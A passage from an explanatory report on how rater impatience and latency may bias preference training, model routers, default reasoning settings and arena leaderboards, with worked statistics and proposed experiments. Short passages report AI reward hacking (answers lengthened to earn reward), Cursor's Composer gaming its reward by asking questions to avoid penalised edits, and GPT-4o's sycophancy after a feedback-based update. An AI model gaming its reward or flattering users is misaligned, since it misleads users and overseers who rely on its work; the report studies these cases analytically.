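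Under such a reward, cutting its reasoning benefits a model only if the answer then scores higher. A speed effect can still reach the model if careful answers have a recognisable style. In the earlier example of a 30-second careful answer and a 5-second quick one, a c of 0.10 lowers the careful answer's score by 45 Elo points. If the wording always shows which kind of answer it is, the reward model can learn that full penalty. If careful-looking and quick-looking wording each match the actual kind of answer only 75% of the time, the expected gap in waiting time halves, and so does the penalty. If the wording doesn't help distinguish the two kinds, the reward model can't learn any of the penalty.

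Even the full penalty would apply to the style of the answer, so a model could avoid it by reasoning just as long and then writing like a fast model. The danger is that some features of a careful answer, such as a stated exception or a second check, also make it useful. Training could remove those features, and the reasoning would then have less to contribute.

The labels in these two examples could not have come from impatient human raters. DeepSeek's V3 model judged each helpfulness pair four times, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear average difference. *Thinking LLMs* also used judge models.

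In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained small models to write out their reasoning before answering everyday requests. A reward model trained on human preference data scored only the answers. They also trained matching models that answered without reasoning. In the strongest pair, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that reasoned first averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks, compared with 35.8 for the other. The Llama models' reasoning also grew longer during training.

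Preference-based training can therefore encourage reasoning, provided the reasoning improves the answer enough for the reward model to give it a higher score. The experiment didn't vary how long raters had waited, so it can't show how much a speed effect in the labels would have weakened the result.

Reasoning can also fail to grow for reasons unrelated to impatience. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that a model's answers quickly grew longer during training while its reasoning stayed about the same length. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task better. Longer answers earned more reward. When the researchers added a length penalty, the reasoning and the answers grew together. In *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), the reasoning of a model trained on long writing tasks grew at first and then levelled off,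 apparently because further planning hardly improved the text.

### When users' reactions are the reward

The wait can affect training much more directly when a developer rewards a model based on how users react to its actual output. The reward then applies to everything the model generated for that request, including any hidden reasoning. If shorter reasoning makes users more likely to accept the result, training reinforces shorter reasoning, even when the final text is the same.

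The coding tool Cursor trains in this way. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is:

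0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Suppose users would accept a certain kind of suggestion 30% of the time if it came promptly but only 20% if it came late. The delay would lower the suggestion's expected reward from +0.05 to −0.05, and the model would learn to stop making it. Latency would affect the reward through users' choices, even though the formula has no term for it.

Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and Jackson and colleagues don't describe a latency term. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. The model probably learned mainly to hold back poor suggestions, which was the purpose of the training.

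Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is a closer parallel to careful reasoning because it works through a whole request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. When the company compared versions on real users, the updated model's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%.

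Cursor therefore recorded latency, but the post doesn't say whether latency was part of the reward. Composer may have become faster because users reacted badly to delays, because the reward explicitly favoured speed, or because it learned to do the same work in fewer steps. It may also have done less work. At one point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that edits were falling and changed the reward. The 10.3% improvement in latency shows that a model can get faster under this kind of training, but it isn't evidence that impatience made Composer less careful.

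OpenAI has also used live feedback to train ChatGPT, though perhaps less directly. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept the model from being too agreeable. It began withdrawing the update three days after release.

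Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could partly reflect speed, since visitors to compar:IA gave slightly more thumbs-down ratings when answers were slow. However, OpenAI describes training in which the model writes new responses and reward signals then rate them. Users wouldn't have rated those new responses, so OpenAI presumably used the old ratings to train something that scores text. The waiting times would then have been left out. OpenAI doesn't mention latency, and GPT-4o had no reasoning stage to shorten. The episode mainly shows how a bias in user feedback can get into a released model. OpenAI's small-scale user tests didn't catch the bias because the people who tried the model seemed to like it.

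### Routers can learn to avoid slow models

A router can learn to avoid a slow model even if nothing in the model's responses shows that it was slow, because the router chooses between models rather than texts. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes RouteLLM, a system trained on preference data to choose between a strong model and a weaker, cheaper one. If the strong model is also slow, and raters saw the wait, their impatience has already affected how often it wins in that data.

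In the running example, a careful model would win 65% of votes at equal waits but only 59% at the actual waits when c is 0.10. Suppose a router learned from these votes and calls the careful model only when its predicted chance of winning is above 60%. It would send the prompt to the quick model instead. The careful model would be unchanged, but users would get its answers less often. Arena's Max routers, which learned from votes, could inherit a speed effect in the same way.

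OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, describes a router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. The company continuously trained the router on signals that included when users switched models, how often they preferred responses, and measured correctness. If users gave up on slow answers and switched to the fast model, the router could learn to choose the reasoning model less often. Measured correctness could have the opposite effect on questions with a checkable answer.

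A developer can also give a router the waiting time explicitly. *Agentic Routing* (2026) profiles each model by its price, latency, reliability with tools and success on similar tasks. With latency recorded separately, the router at least has the information to distinguish a slow model from a bad one.

### Why OpenAI removed the router for free users

In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending free users' questions to reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which summarises reporting by WIRED. Free users and subscribers to Go, the cheapest plan, would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default but could still select reasoning manually. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic routing.

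The router had greatly increased the use of reasoning. Days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A source told WIRED that the router reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI said feedback showed that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. This is the most prominent case of a company apparently cutting back on reasoning because people wouldn't wait. However, The Decoder gives no figure for the lost use and no comparison with similar users who didn't have the router.

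Judging by Altman's figures, the effect on daily use seems to have been either small overall or strong among the people affected. If the router brought reasoning to about 6 more of every 100 daily users, about one in six of those people would have to stay away for total use to fall by 1%. A smaller share would be enough if many more people got a slow answer at some point over several weeks, or if use of reasoning kept rising after Altman gave the figures.

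Cost is a strong rival explanation. Reasoning models are more expensive to run, and free users pay nothing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the change as a way to save money. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, which fits this explanation well because they used reasoning more and would have had to wait too. But they may also have had harder questions and more patience, so the difference doesn't settle whether cost or waiting time explains the change.

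Free users may also have seen little benefit from the extra reasoning. Several OpenAI employees told The Information that improvements in the model's intelligence didn't seem to matter to most ChatGPT users. Someone asking for a recipe, for example, may gain nothing from waiting even slightly longer.

The router was unpopular for other reasons too. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, Goldman (2025) reports that users objected to no longer controlling which model they used and to losing older models they liked. Some complained of inconsistent answers, and OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing. Any of these problems could have reduced daily use.

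### Default reasoning time went down, and once went back up

Changes to default settings are the clearest evidence that complaints about waiting can reduce how much a model reasons. In September 2025 OpenAI let paying users choose how long GPT-5 Thinking reasons. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a new ‘thinking’ control* describes this as a response to complaints that GPT-5 was sometimes too slow. A new Standard setting became the default, and the old default for Plus users remained available as Extended.

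OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record further cuts for GPT-5.2 Thinking in early 2026. Anthropic made a similar change to its coding agent, Claude Code, and explained it in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Date | Change | Reason the company gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2026 | ChatGPT's Standard and Light thinking times lowered | Users "prefer faster responses" | Extended also fell by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February |
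| 3 February 2026 | Standard lowered slightly again | Testing | The notes record no reversal for GPT-5.2 |
| 4 March 2026 | Claude Code's default effort lowered from high to medium | Very long waits and heavy token use | Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April |

OpenAI says it bases such changes on experiments that look for the best balance between quality and speed, but it doesn't say what it measured. If it counted how often people continued a conversation, it would detect even a modest dislike of waiting, which reduced follow-up questions on compar:IA, but it would miss errors that people didn't notice.

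People asked to judge quality may favour the slower option. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it recommended the model for difficult questions where waiting a few minutes was worthwhile. Expert reviewers preferred it to o3, which thinks for less time, in every category tested. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reviewers waited for the answers.

The Claude Code case is more informative because Anthropic described both the complaints and the reversal. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks, and the company made it the default. Soon afterward, users reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made the setting easier to change, but most users stayed on medium. More complaints eventually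 persuaded the company to restore the high default, and users said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

From 26 March, a separate bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it forgetful. An instruction to write more briefly, added on 16 April, also contributed to a 3% drop on one evaluation. The bug may have influenced the later complaints about effort, but it can't explain those from the first three weeks. Anthropic published no count of complaints, so the size of the reaction is unknown.

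Anthropic may have chosen medium effort partly to save computing power. Medium effort also made users' allowances last longer, and Fortune (2026) reported suspicions that the company was short of computing capacity. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, denied that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model. He also said the company would test high effort as the default for business customers, despite the extra tokens and latency.

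People's behaviour is not always a reliable guide to their preferences. Most users didn't switch back to high effort, so a company that looked only at their settings could have concluded that they liked medium. Similarly, before ChatGPT had the router, fewer than 1% of free users used reasoning on a given day. Some may have disliked waiting, but others probably never changed the default.

None of these changes trained a model to reason less. A company can reverse a default in a day, and users can often override it. But defaults could affect later training. If most users get fast answers, most of their feedback will be about fast answers, and developers will have fewer labels that show when longer reasoning helped.

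### Developers also penalise length deliberately

A model may reason briefly because its developer added a length penalty, which subtracts reward for each extra token. The usual purpose is to save time and computing power. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) shows why a fixed penalty can also reduce accuracy. If Acc(L) is the accuracy after L tokens of reasoning and λ is the penalty per token, training maximises:

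Acc(L) − λL

This reward is highest at the length where one more token raises accuracy by exactly λ. Accuracy is still rising at that point, so the model stops before accuracy peaks.

Suppose accuracy is 70% after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, 76% after 2,000, 78% after 3,000 and 79% after 4,000, with no further gain. If the penalty for each thousand tokens is equivalent to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, the 6-point gain from continuing to 2,000 tokens outweighs it, but the 2-point gain from continuing to 3,000 doesn't. The model therefore stops at 2,000 tokens, where its accuracy is 3 points below the 79% it could reach.

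Impatient users could produce the same result through live feedback. If each token of reasoning adds to the wait and waiting lowers the reward, then the wait per token multiplied by the reward lost per second acts as λ. Telling whether the penalty came from users or developers would therefore require the training records, because either could lead a model to reason briefly.

Developers can make the penalty gentler on hard tasks. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a later version of Cursor's agent, describes a penalty that rises more slowly as the work gets longer. It counts thinking tokens, tool calls and several other kinds of effort. With one simple choice of its two constants, the penalty for x units of effort is:

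2(√(1 + x) − 1)

The first 3 units reduce the reward by 2 points, while 3 more units after the first 120 reduce it by only 0.27. With other constants, the curve approaches a logarithm, the same shape that the voting equation uses for waits. Cursor's reasoning is also similar, since it argues that users feel extra effort more acutely on easy tasks. The company added this penalty to give programmers a better experience, based on a deliberate judgment about what users want. The report doesn't derive the penalty from users' votes.

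### Checked answers push towards more reasoning

On maths and coding problems, developers can reward a model for correct answers without using raters. This tends to lengthen reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with rewards for accuracy and format, gave longer responses as its performance improved.

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines why a reward for correctness alone would make a model think more. The training method, GRPO, samples five answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. A correct answer gets a weight of +1.79 if it is the only correct one of the five, but +0.45 if four are correct. Questions with few correct answers tend to be harder, and their correct answers tend to contain more deliberate thinking, so the answers with the most thinking often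 get the largest weights. When the researchers gave every sampled answer the same weight, the model barely moved towards thinking.

This pressure can offset the effect of rater impatience in a model trained on both kinds of reward. It may not help much with essays, advice or plans, where no program can check the answer. Bhaskar and colleagues found that models trained to reason on maths scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than their own models, which were trained with a preference-based reward. Preference labels matter most in these open-ended tasks, so a speed effect would probably do the most damage there.

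### Nobody seems to have tested the whole chain

No published experiment appears to compare a model trained on labels from raters who waited for answers with one trained on labels from raters who saw the same answers without waiting. The claim that impatience teaches models to avoid careful reasoning therefore rests on separate findings about votes, reward models and product decisions.

The closest work, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), uses the time a rater takes to decide. It starts from a standard model of decision-making in which people choose faster when they have a stronger preference. Without these times, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. By including them, the method can recover the average preference of a group whose members disagree. The researchers tested it on simulated data and on people's choices between rewards received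 at different times.

Impatience could cause errors in a method that treats quick choices as strong preferences, because a rater who is tired of waiting may choose the first finished answer at once. Starting the clock when the rater sends the prompt would cause a different error, because the method would count the model's delay as the rater's hesitation.

Termignon and colleagues hope that other researchers will use compar:IA's public data to find biases and filter or correct them before training. The data include latency, so researchers could compare reward models trained with and without a correction for it. The 474 decisive votes between a replayed answer and a fresh one are the cleanest part of the data, but they are far too few for this comparison.

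## How to separate speed from quality

To find out whether rater impatience changes what a model learns from preference labels, researchers need votes in which an answer's timing varies independently of its text. In ordinary arena votes, the model that writes an answer also largely determines how long it takes. Researchers can vary the timing separately when they collect the votes, or try to correct for its effect afterwards. Correction takes fewer resources, but it can produce badly wrong scores.

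### Controlling what raters see

The simplest control is to hide both responses until both are ready, as Zhuo and colleagues did when comparing code, so that raters can't penalize a model for being slower. But the votes then can't be used to estimate how speed affects preferences, and a long wait may still make raters careless or drive them away.

Scale AI partly controls for speed when it compares voice models. Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Voice Showdown* that the software holds both answers until each model has produced its first token, then starts them together. This equalises the time to first token, but one answer can still progress faster and finish earlier. Termignon and colleagues warn that differences in generation time may affect compar:IA users' attention even though the two answers appear together.

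The software can also finish both answers before showing either, then stream them at the same pace, which has to suit most readers. Xiao and Yang (2025), in *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, had people adjust the speed of streaming text until it felt comfortable. Across ten passages, 6 words a second was fast enough for 65% of readers, and 13 was fast enough for 95%. Zhou and colleagues found that 600 words a minute worked best. That is 10 words a second, which would be fast enough for between 85% and 90% of readers.

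People read difficult text more slowly. A bedtime story had to stream at 21 words a second to keep up with 99% of readers, but an explanation of economics needed only 12. Both answers in a pair should still stream at the same pace, because setting a separate pace for each would bring back a difference in timing. Even with replay at the same pace, nobody can read two streams at once, and the longer answer finishes later.

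Another option is to give the finished pairs to new raters, who never wait for a model. If the original raters chose the quick answer more often than the new ones, impatience is one possible cause. But the new raters didn't write the prompts and may not know the subject, so the two groups could disagree for other reasons. A better design uses only new raters and shows a random half of them the answers with their original timing. Researchers can add timing back to stored answers. In *STITCH* (2025), a paper on voice models that reason, they inserted silence into recordings to represent each model's delay, then asked people to compare how responsive the models were.

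Adding random delays to answers in a live arena tests the effect of speed on real users with their own prompts. The software picks the delay without regard to the model, so delayed and undelayed answers should be equally good on average, and comparing their ratings directly measures the effect of the extra seconds. However, the software can only slow answers down, and an extra 5 seconds doubles a 5-second wait but lengthens a 40-second one by only an eighth. Raters may also react differently to an unexplained delay than to one they know the model spent reasoning.

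Asking about quality and speed in separate questions doesn't solve the problem, because the way an answer arrives can influence even a judgment of its content. Visitors to compar:IA called the same text less complete when it appeared as a replay.

### An experiment with identical texts

An experiment could separate the parts of a wait by showing the same stored pairs of answers with different timings. Each pair would answer one prompt, and experts would have confirmed in advance that one answer is better. In every comparison, the software would randomly choose one answer as the reference. The reference would start after 2 seconds, stream at 10 words a second and show no reasoning. For the other answer, the software would choose each of these settings at random:

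| What varies | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 2 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Writing pace | 10 words a second | 100 words a second |
| Stored reasoning | Hidden | Shown above the answer |

The settings make eight combinations, and every text would appear in all of them. With a 2-second delay and visible reasoning, raters would see the reasoning almost at once, so researchers could separate its effect from the effect of the wait.

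Knowing which answer is better helps distinguish a dislike of waiting from careless reading. Suppose the better answer would win 65% of votes when the waits are equal. If raters dislike waiting, its share might fall to 60% when it is delayed and rise to about 70% when the other answer is delayed. If the wait only makes raters careless, the better answer might win 60% whichever answer is delayed.

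Chen and colleagues propose a test of why the display matters. They would tell half the raters that software sets the pace of the text, regardless of how much work the model did. If the display then had less effect on these raters, even though the text was just as comfortable to read, the other raters had probably taken the pace as a sign of effort. If the effect didn't weaken, ease of reading would be the likelier cause. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking raters how likely a specific, checkable claim is to be correct before asking for an overall judgment. This would show whether delivery changes beliefs about accuracy or only the reasons people give for a vote.

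### How many votes it would take

For win rates near 50%, the number of votes needed in each arm (the group of votes collected under one setting) is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / d² = 3.92 / d²

Here d is the difference in win rates that the experiment should detect, with 2 percentage points written as 0.02. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d. An experiment needs about 9,800 votes per arm to detect a difference of 2 points and about 1,600 to detect 5.

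Every vote counts towards all three comparisons in the table, so 19,600 votes are enough to detect an average effect of 2 points in each. Detecting whether visible reasoning changes the effect of the delay by 2 points would take about 78,400 votes, because that test compares one difference with another.

The expected speed effect is smaller for longer answers. Suppose c, the penalty for each doubling of the total wait, is 0.10. At 10 words a second, a 100-word answer takes 12 seconds with the short delay and 50 with the long one, and it loses about 5 points with the long delay. A 300-word answer takes 32 or 70 seconds and loses only about 3 points. Detecting the penalty on the 300-word answers would take about three times as many votes.

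A live arena would need many more conversations than decisive votes. In the data Chen and colleagues used to study replays, only about 22% of conversations with two fresh answers ended in a decisive vote. At that rate, collecting 19,600 decisive votes would take about 88,000 conversations. Using paid raters who must choose an answer would reduce this number, but they might tolerate waiting differently from people asking their own questions.

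The formula also assumes independent votes. *CoArena* (2026), which describes an arena for AI agents, notes that a small number of people supply most of the judgments in a young arena. On Showdown, however, Scale AI reports that 95.3% of comparisons came from users who each made fewer than 20. If each rater cast 20 votes under a single setting and those votes had a correlation of 0.05, the experiment would need nearly twice as many votes. Changing the settings from one comparison to the next mostly avoids this increase, but it also shows raters how fast an answer can arrive, which may make them less patient.

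### Adding a latency term to the ranking

When an arena has already collected its votes, an analyst can try to remove the effect of timing statistically. The method comes from style control, which Chatbot Arena introduced in August 2024 to adjust for length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post from the group that ran the site, explains how it adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model. For length, the difference is:

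(length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. After rescaling the features to make their effects comparable, LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length and no more than 0.031 for lists, headers or bold text. If two models were equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer on this relative scale would win about 56% of votes. With the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. According to Huang and colleagues, the style-controlled ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025.

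A latency term works the same way:

log-odds(A beats B) = βA − βB + γ(wA − wB)

As before, β is a model's strength and w is the base-2 logarithm of the total wait. If γ measured only raters' dislike of waiting, it would equal −c.

If each model always took the same time to respond, the regression couldn't distinguish the model's speed from its strength, because both would be constant. The estimate of γ therefore depends on how each model's response time varies. A busy server may cause that variation, but so may a hard prompt or longer reasoning.

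### How the adjustment can go wrong

In the invented data below, raters compare a careful model with a quick one that always answers in 5 seconds. When servers are busy, the careful model takes twice as long but gives the same answers.

| Prompts | Servers | Careful model's time | Votes | Careful model's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Normal | 10 seconds | 200 | 95 |
| Easy | Busy | 20 seconds | 200 | 90 |
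| Hard | Normal | 40 seconds | 200 | 140 |
| Hard | Busy | 80 seconds | 200 | 136 |

These numbers are calculated assuming that raters dislike waiting, with c at 0.10. If both models took equally long to respond, the careful model would win half the votes on easy prompts and 76% on hard ones, or 63% overall. The methods below are meant to estimate those values from the votes.

| Method | Effect of a doubled wait on log-odds | Careful model wins at equal waits |
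|---|---|---|
| True values | −0.10 | 63% |
| No adjustment | None assumed | 58% |
| Adjusting for time | +0.36 | 36% |
| Adjusting for time and difficulty | −0.10 | 63% |
| Comparing busy and normal servers | −0.09 | 63% |

Adjusting for time alone gets even the direction of the effect wrong. As in the earlier Showdown example, hard prompts have both longer waits and more wins, so the regression associates longer waits with winning and makes the better model look much worse than its rival. The unadjusted result is off by 5 points, and the adjusted result is off by 27.

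Adding prompt difficulty fixes the problem here because the labels "easy" and "hard" capture every relevant difference between the prompts. Real labels are less precise, so some prompts with the same label would still need more reasoning than others.

Even perfect labels can't separate the effect of speed from that of quality when longer reasoning improves the answer. Suppose a model gets the same prompt twice, reasons for longer the second time and finds a mistake it had missed. Removing the association between time and winning would also remove credit for the improvement that the extra time made possible. The regression can't distinguish the effect of delivering the same careful answer sooner from the effect of making the model finish its reasoning sooner. This could explain why adjusting for loading time on Showdown mostly lowered slow models in the ranking.

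Length causes a related problem because longer answers take longer to write. When two features usually occur together, the estimated effect of each depends on whether the analyst adjusts for the other. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) found this with formatting in compar:IA votes. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 20.4% higher odds of winning when they adjusted only for formatting, and 11.0% higher odds when they also adjusted for length and language. An estimate for latency could change just as much depending on whether the analyst adjusts for length.

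Style control has the same weakness. LMSYS acknowledged this from the start, giving the example of a chain of thought, which can make an answer both longer and better. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) repeated the warning when it extended the method to an answer's emotional tone.

Zilinskas and colleagues also tested whether style control brings compar:IA's ranking closer to measures of ability that don't rely on votes. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks, although each change could be due to chance. On the broadest benchmark, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.70. Adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.64 and moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. A large change in a ranking therefore doesn't prove that an adjustment has removed a bias.

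### Using the same text or a busy server

Comparing votes on the same text avoids the main flaw of the latency term, because timing can't be mistaken for quality when the words don't change. But the result applies only to texts that occur more than once and to repeated ways of showing them. On compar:IA, the repeated texts were mostly answers to common prompts, and neither way of showing them resembled a 40-second wait for an answer to a new and difficult question.

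Server congestion affects answers to any prompt, so comparing busy and normal servers can cover a much wider range of questions. In the invented data, this comparison gives nearly the right answer without difficulty labels, because hard prompts are equally common on busy and normal servers and the delay doesn't change the text. Either assumption may fail under real congestion. On compar:IA, for example, models wrote slightly less reasoning when servers were busy.

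Using congestion to measure the effect of speed also requires a lot of data. In the example, doubling the wait lowers the careful model's share by 2.25 points, from 58.75% to 56.5%. A real analyst with only 400 votes under each condition couldn't distinguish this drop from chance, and would need about 7,700 under each. An arena could instead add random delays, which could be larger than the small changes caused by congestion on compar:IA. The analyst then wouldn't have to assume that busy days differ from other days only in speed.

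A latency term may be most useful when combined with such an experiment. The analyst would estimate c from the random delays alone, then use that value to correct the other votes. The correction would still be approximate if raters react differently to delays spent reasoning than to random ones, but the analyst wouldn't mistake the benefit of reasoning for a preference for slow answers.

### Keeping a record of people who don't vote

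Even with random delays, the raters who stay to vote may differ between the delayed and undelayed groups. Suppose 600 of 1,000 raters vote when there is no delay and 480 of 1,000 vote when one answer is late, and that answer wins exactly half the votes in both groups. Data containing only the votes would show no speed effect, even though the delay reduced the number of voters by a fifth.

Depending on how those 120 people would have voted, the late answer's true share could be from 40% to 60%. This uncertainty of ±10 points is far larger than the 2-point effect that 9,800 votes per arm could detect, and collecting more votes wouldn't reduce it. It would stay within ±2 points only if the delay drove away no more than 4% of voters.

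The arena should therefore record every comparison from the moment the rater sends the prompt, including the assigned delay, when each answer's first and last words appeared on the rater's screen, and whether the rater voted, skipped or left. compar:IA's public data leave out unfinished answers, and their recorded times come from the server rather than the rater's browser.

Studies should also record ties, because timing can affect how often people declare one. Among compar:IA visitors who voted, replaying one of the answers made a tie 9.8 points less likely, from a base of 36.1%. Replays lost 25.8 points in decisive votes but 15.9 points when Chen and colleagues counted a tie as half a win. An analyst who discards ties may therefore be comparing different sets of voters and overstating how much the average vote changed.

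### Publishing separate scores for the text and the service

An arena can publish one score for the text and another for the service. The text score would come from votes in which both answers had the same timing. The service score would come from votes with each model's normal timing, and the arena would show the typical wait beside it. In the running example with c at 0.10, the careful model would win 65% of votes on its text and 59% as a service, so readers could see that its slowness lowered its win rate by 6 percentage points.

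Some leaderboards already separate their results in similar ways. Voice Showdown lets readers switch between rankings with and without style control, and Cognition gave its coding leaderboard a separate Speed tab. For voice agents, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports both a preference score based on votes and the share of tasks completed. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side, because neither is a definitive measure of quality. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st.

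Neither score would measure the harm from a delay that both answers share. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting, alongside the preference scores, how often people continue a conversation. To compare models fairly, an arena could assign one model at random to each conversation and count how many users ask another question or return later. Because satisfied users may also stop, Chen and colleagues suggest linking this measure to whether the user's task succeeded.

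Cognition argues for early voting on the grounds that users experience an answer and its wait together, so a score for the text alone can seem artificial. That is a good reason to publish a service score, but a single combined score can't show what needs to improve. A model that wins 59% of votes might have excellent answers and slow servers, or slightly weaker answers that arrive on time. Faster hardware would help the first model much more than the second.

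Speed and quality can never be completely separated, because raters have to see the text in some form. Showing it all at once may favour people who skim, while streaming it suits people who like to read along. Researchers should therefore report which display the raters used alongside any text score.
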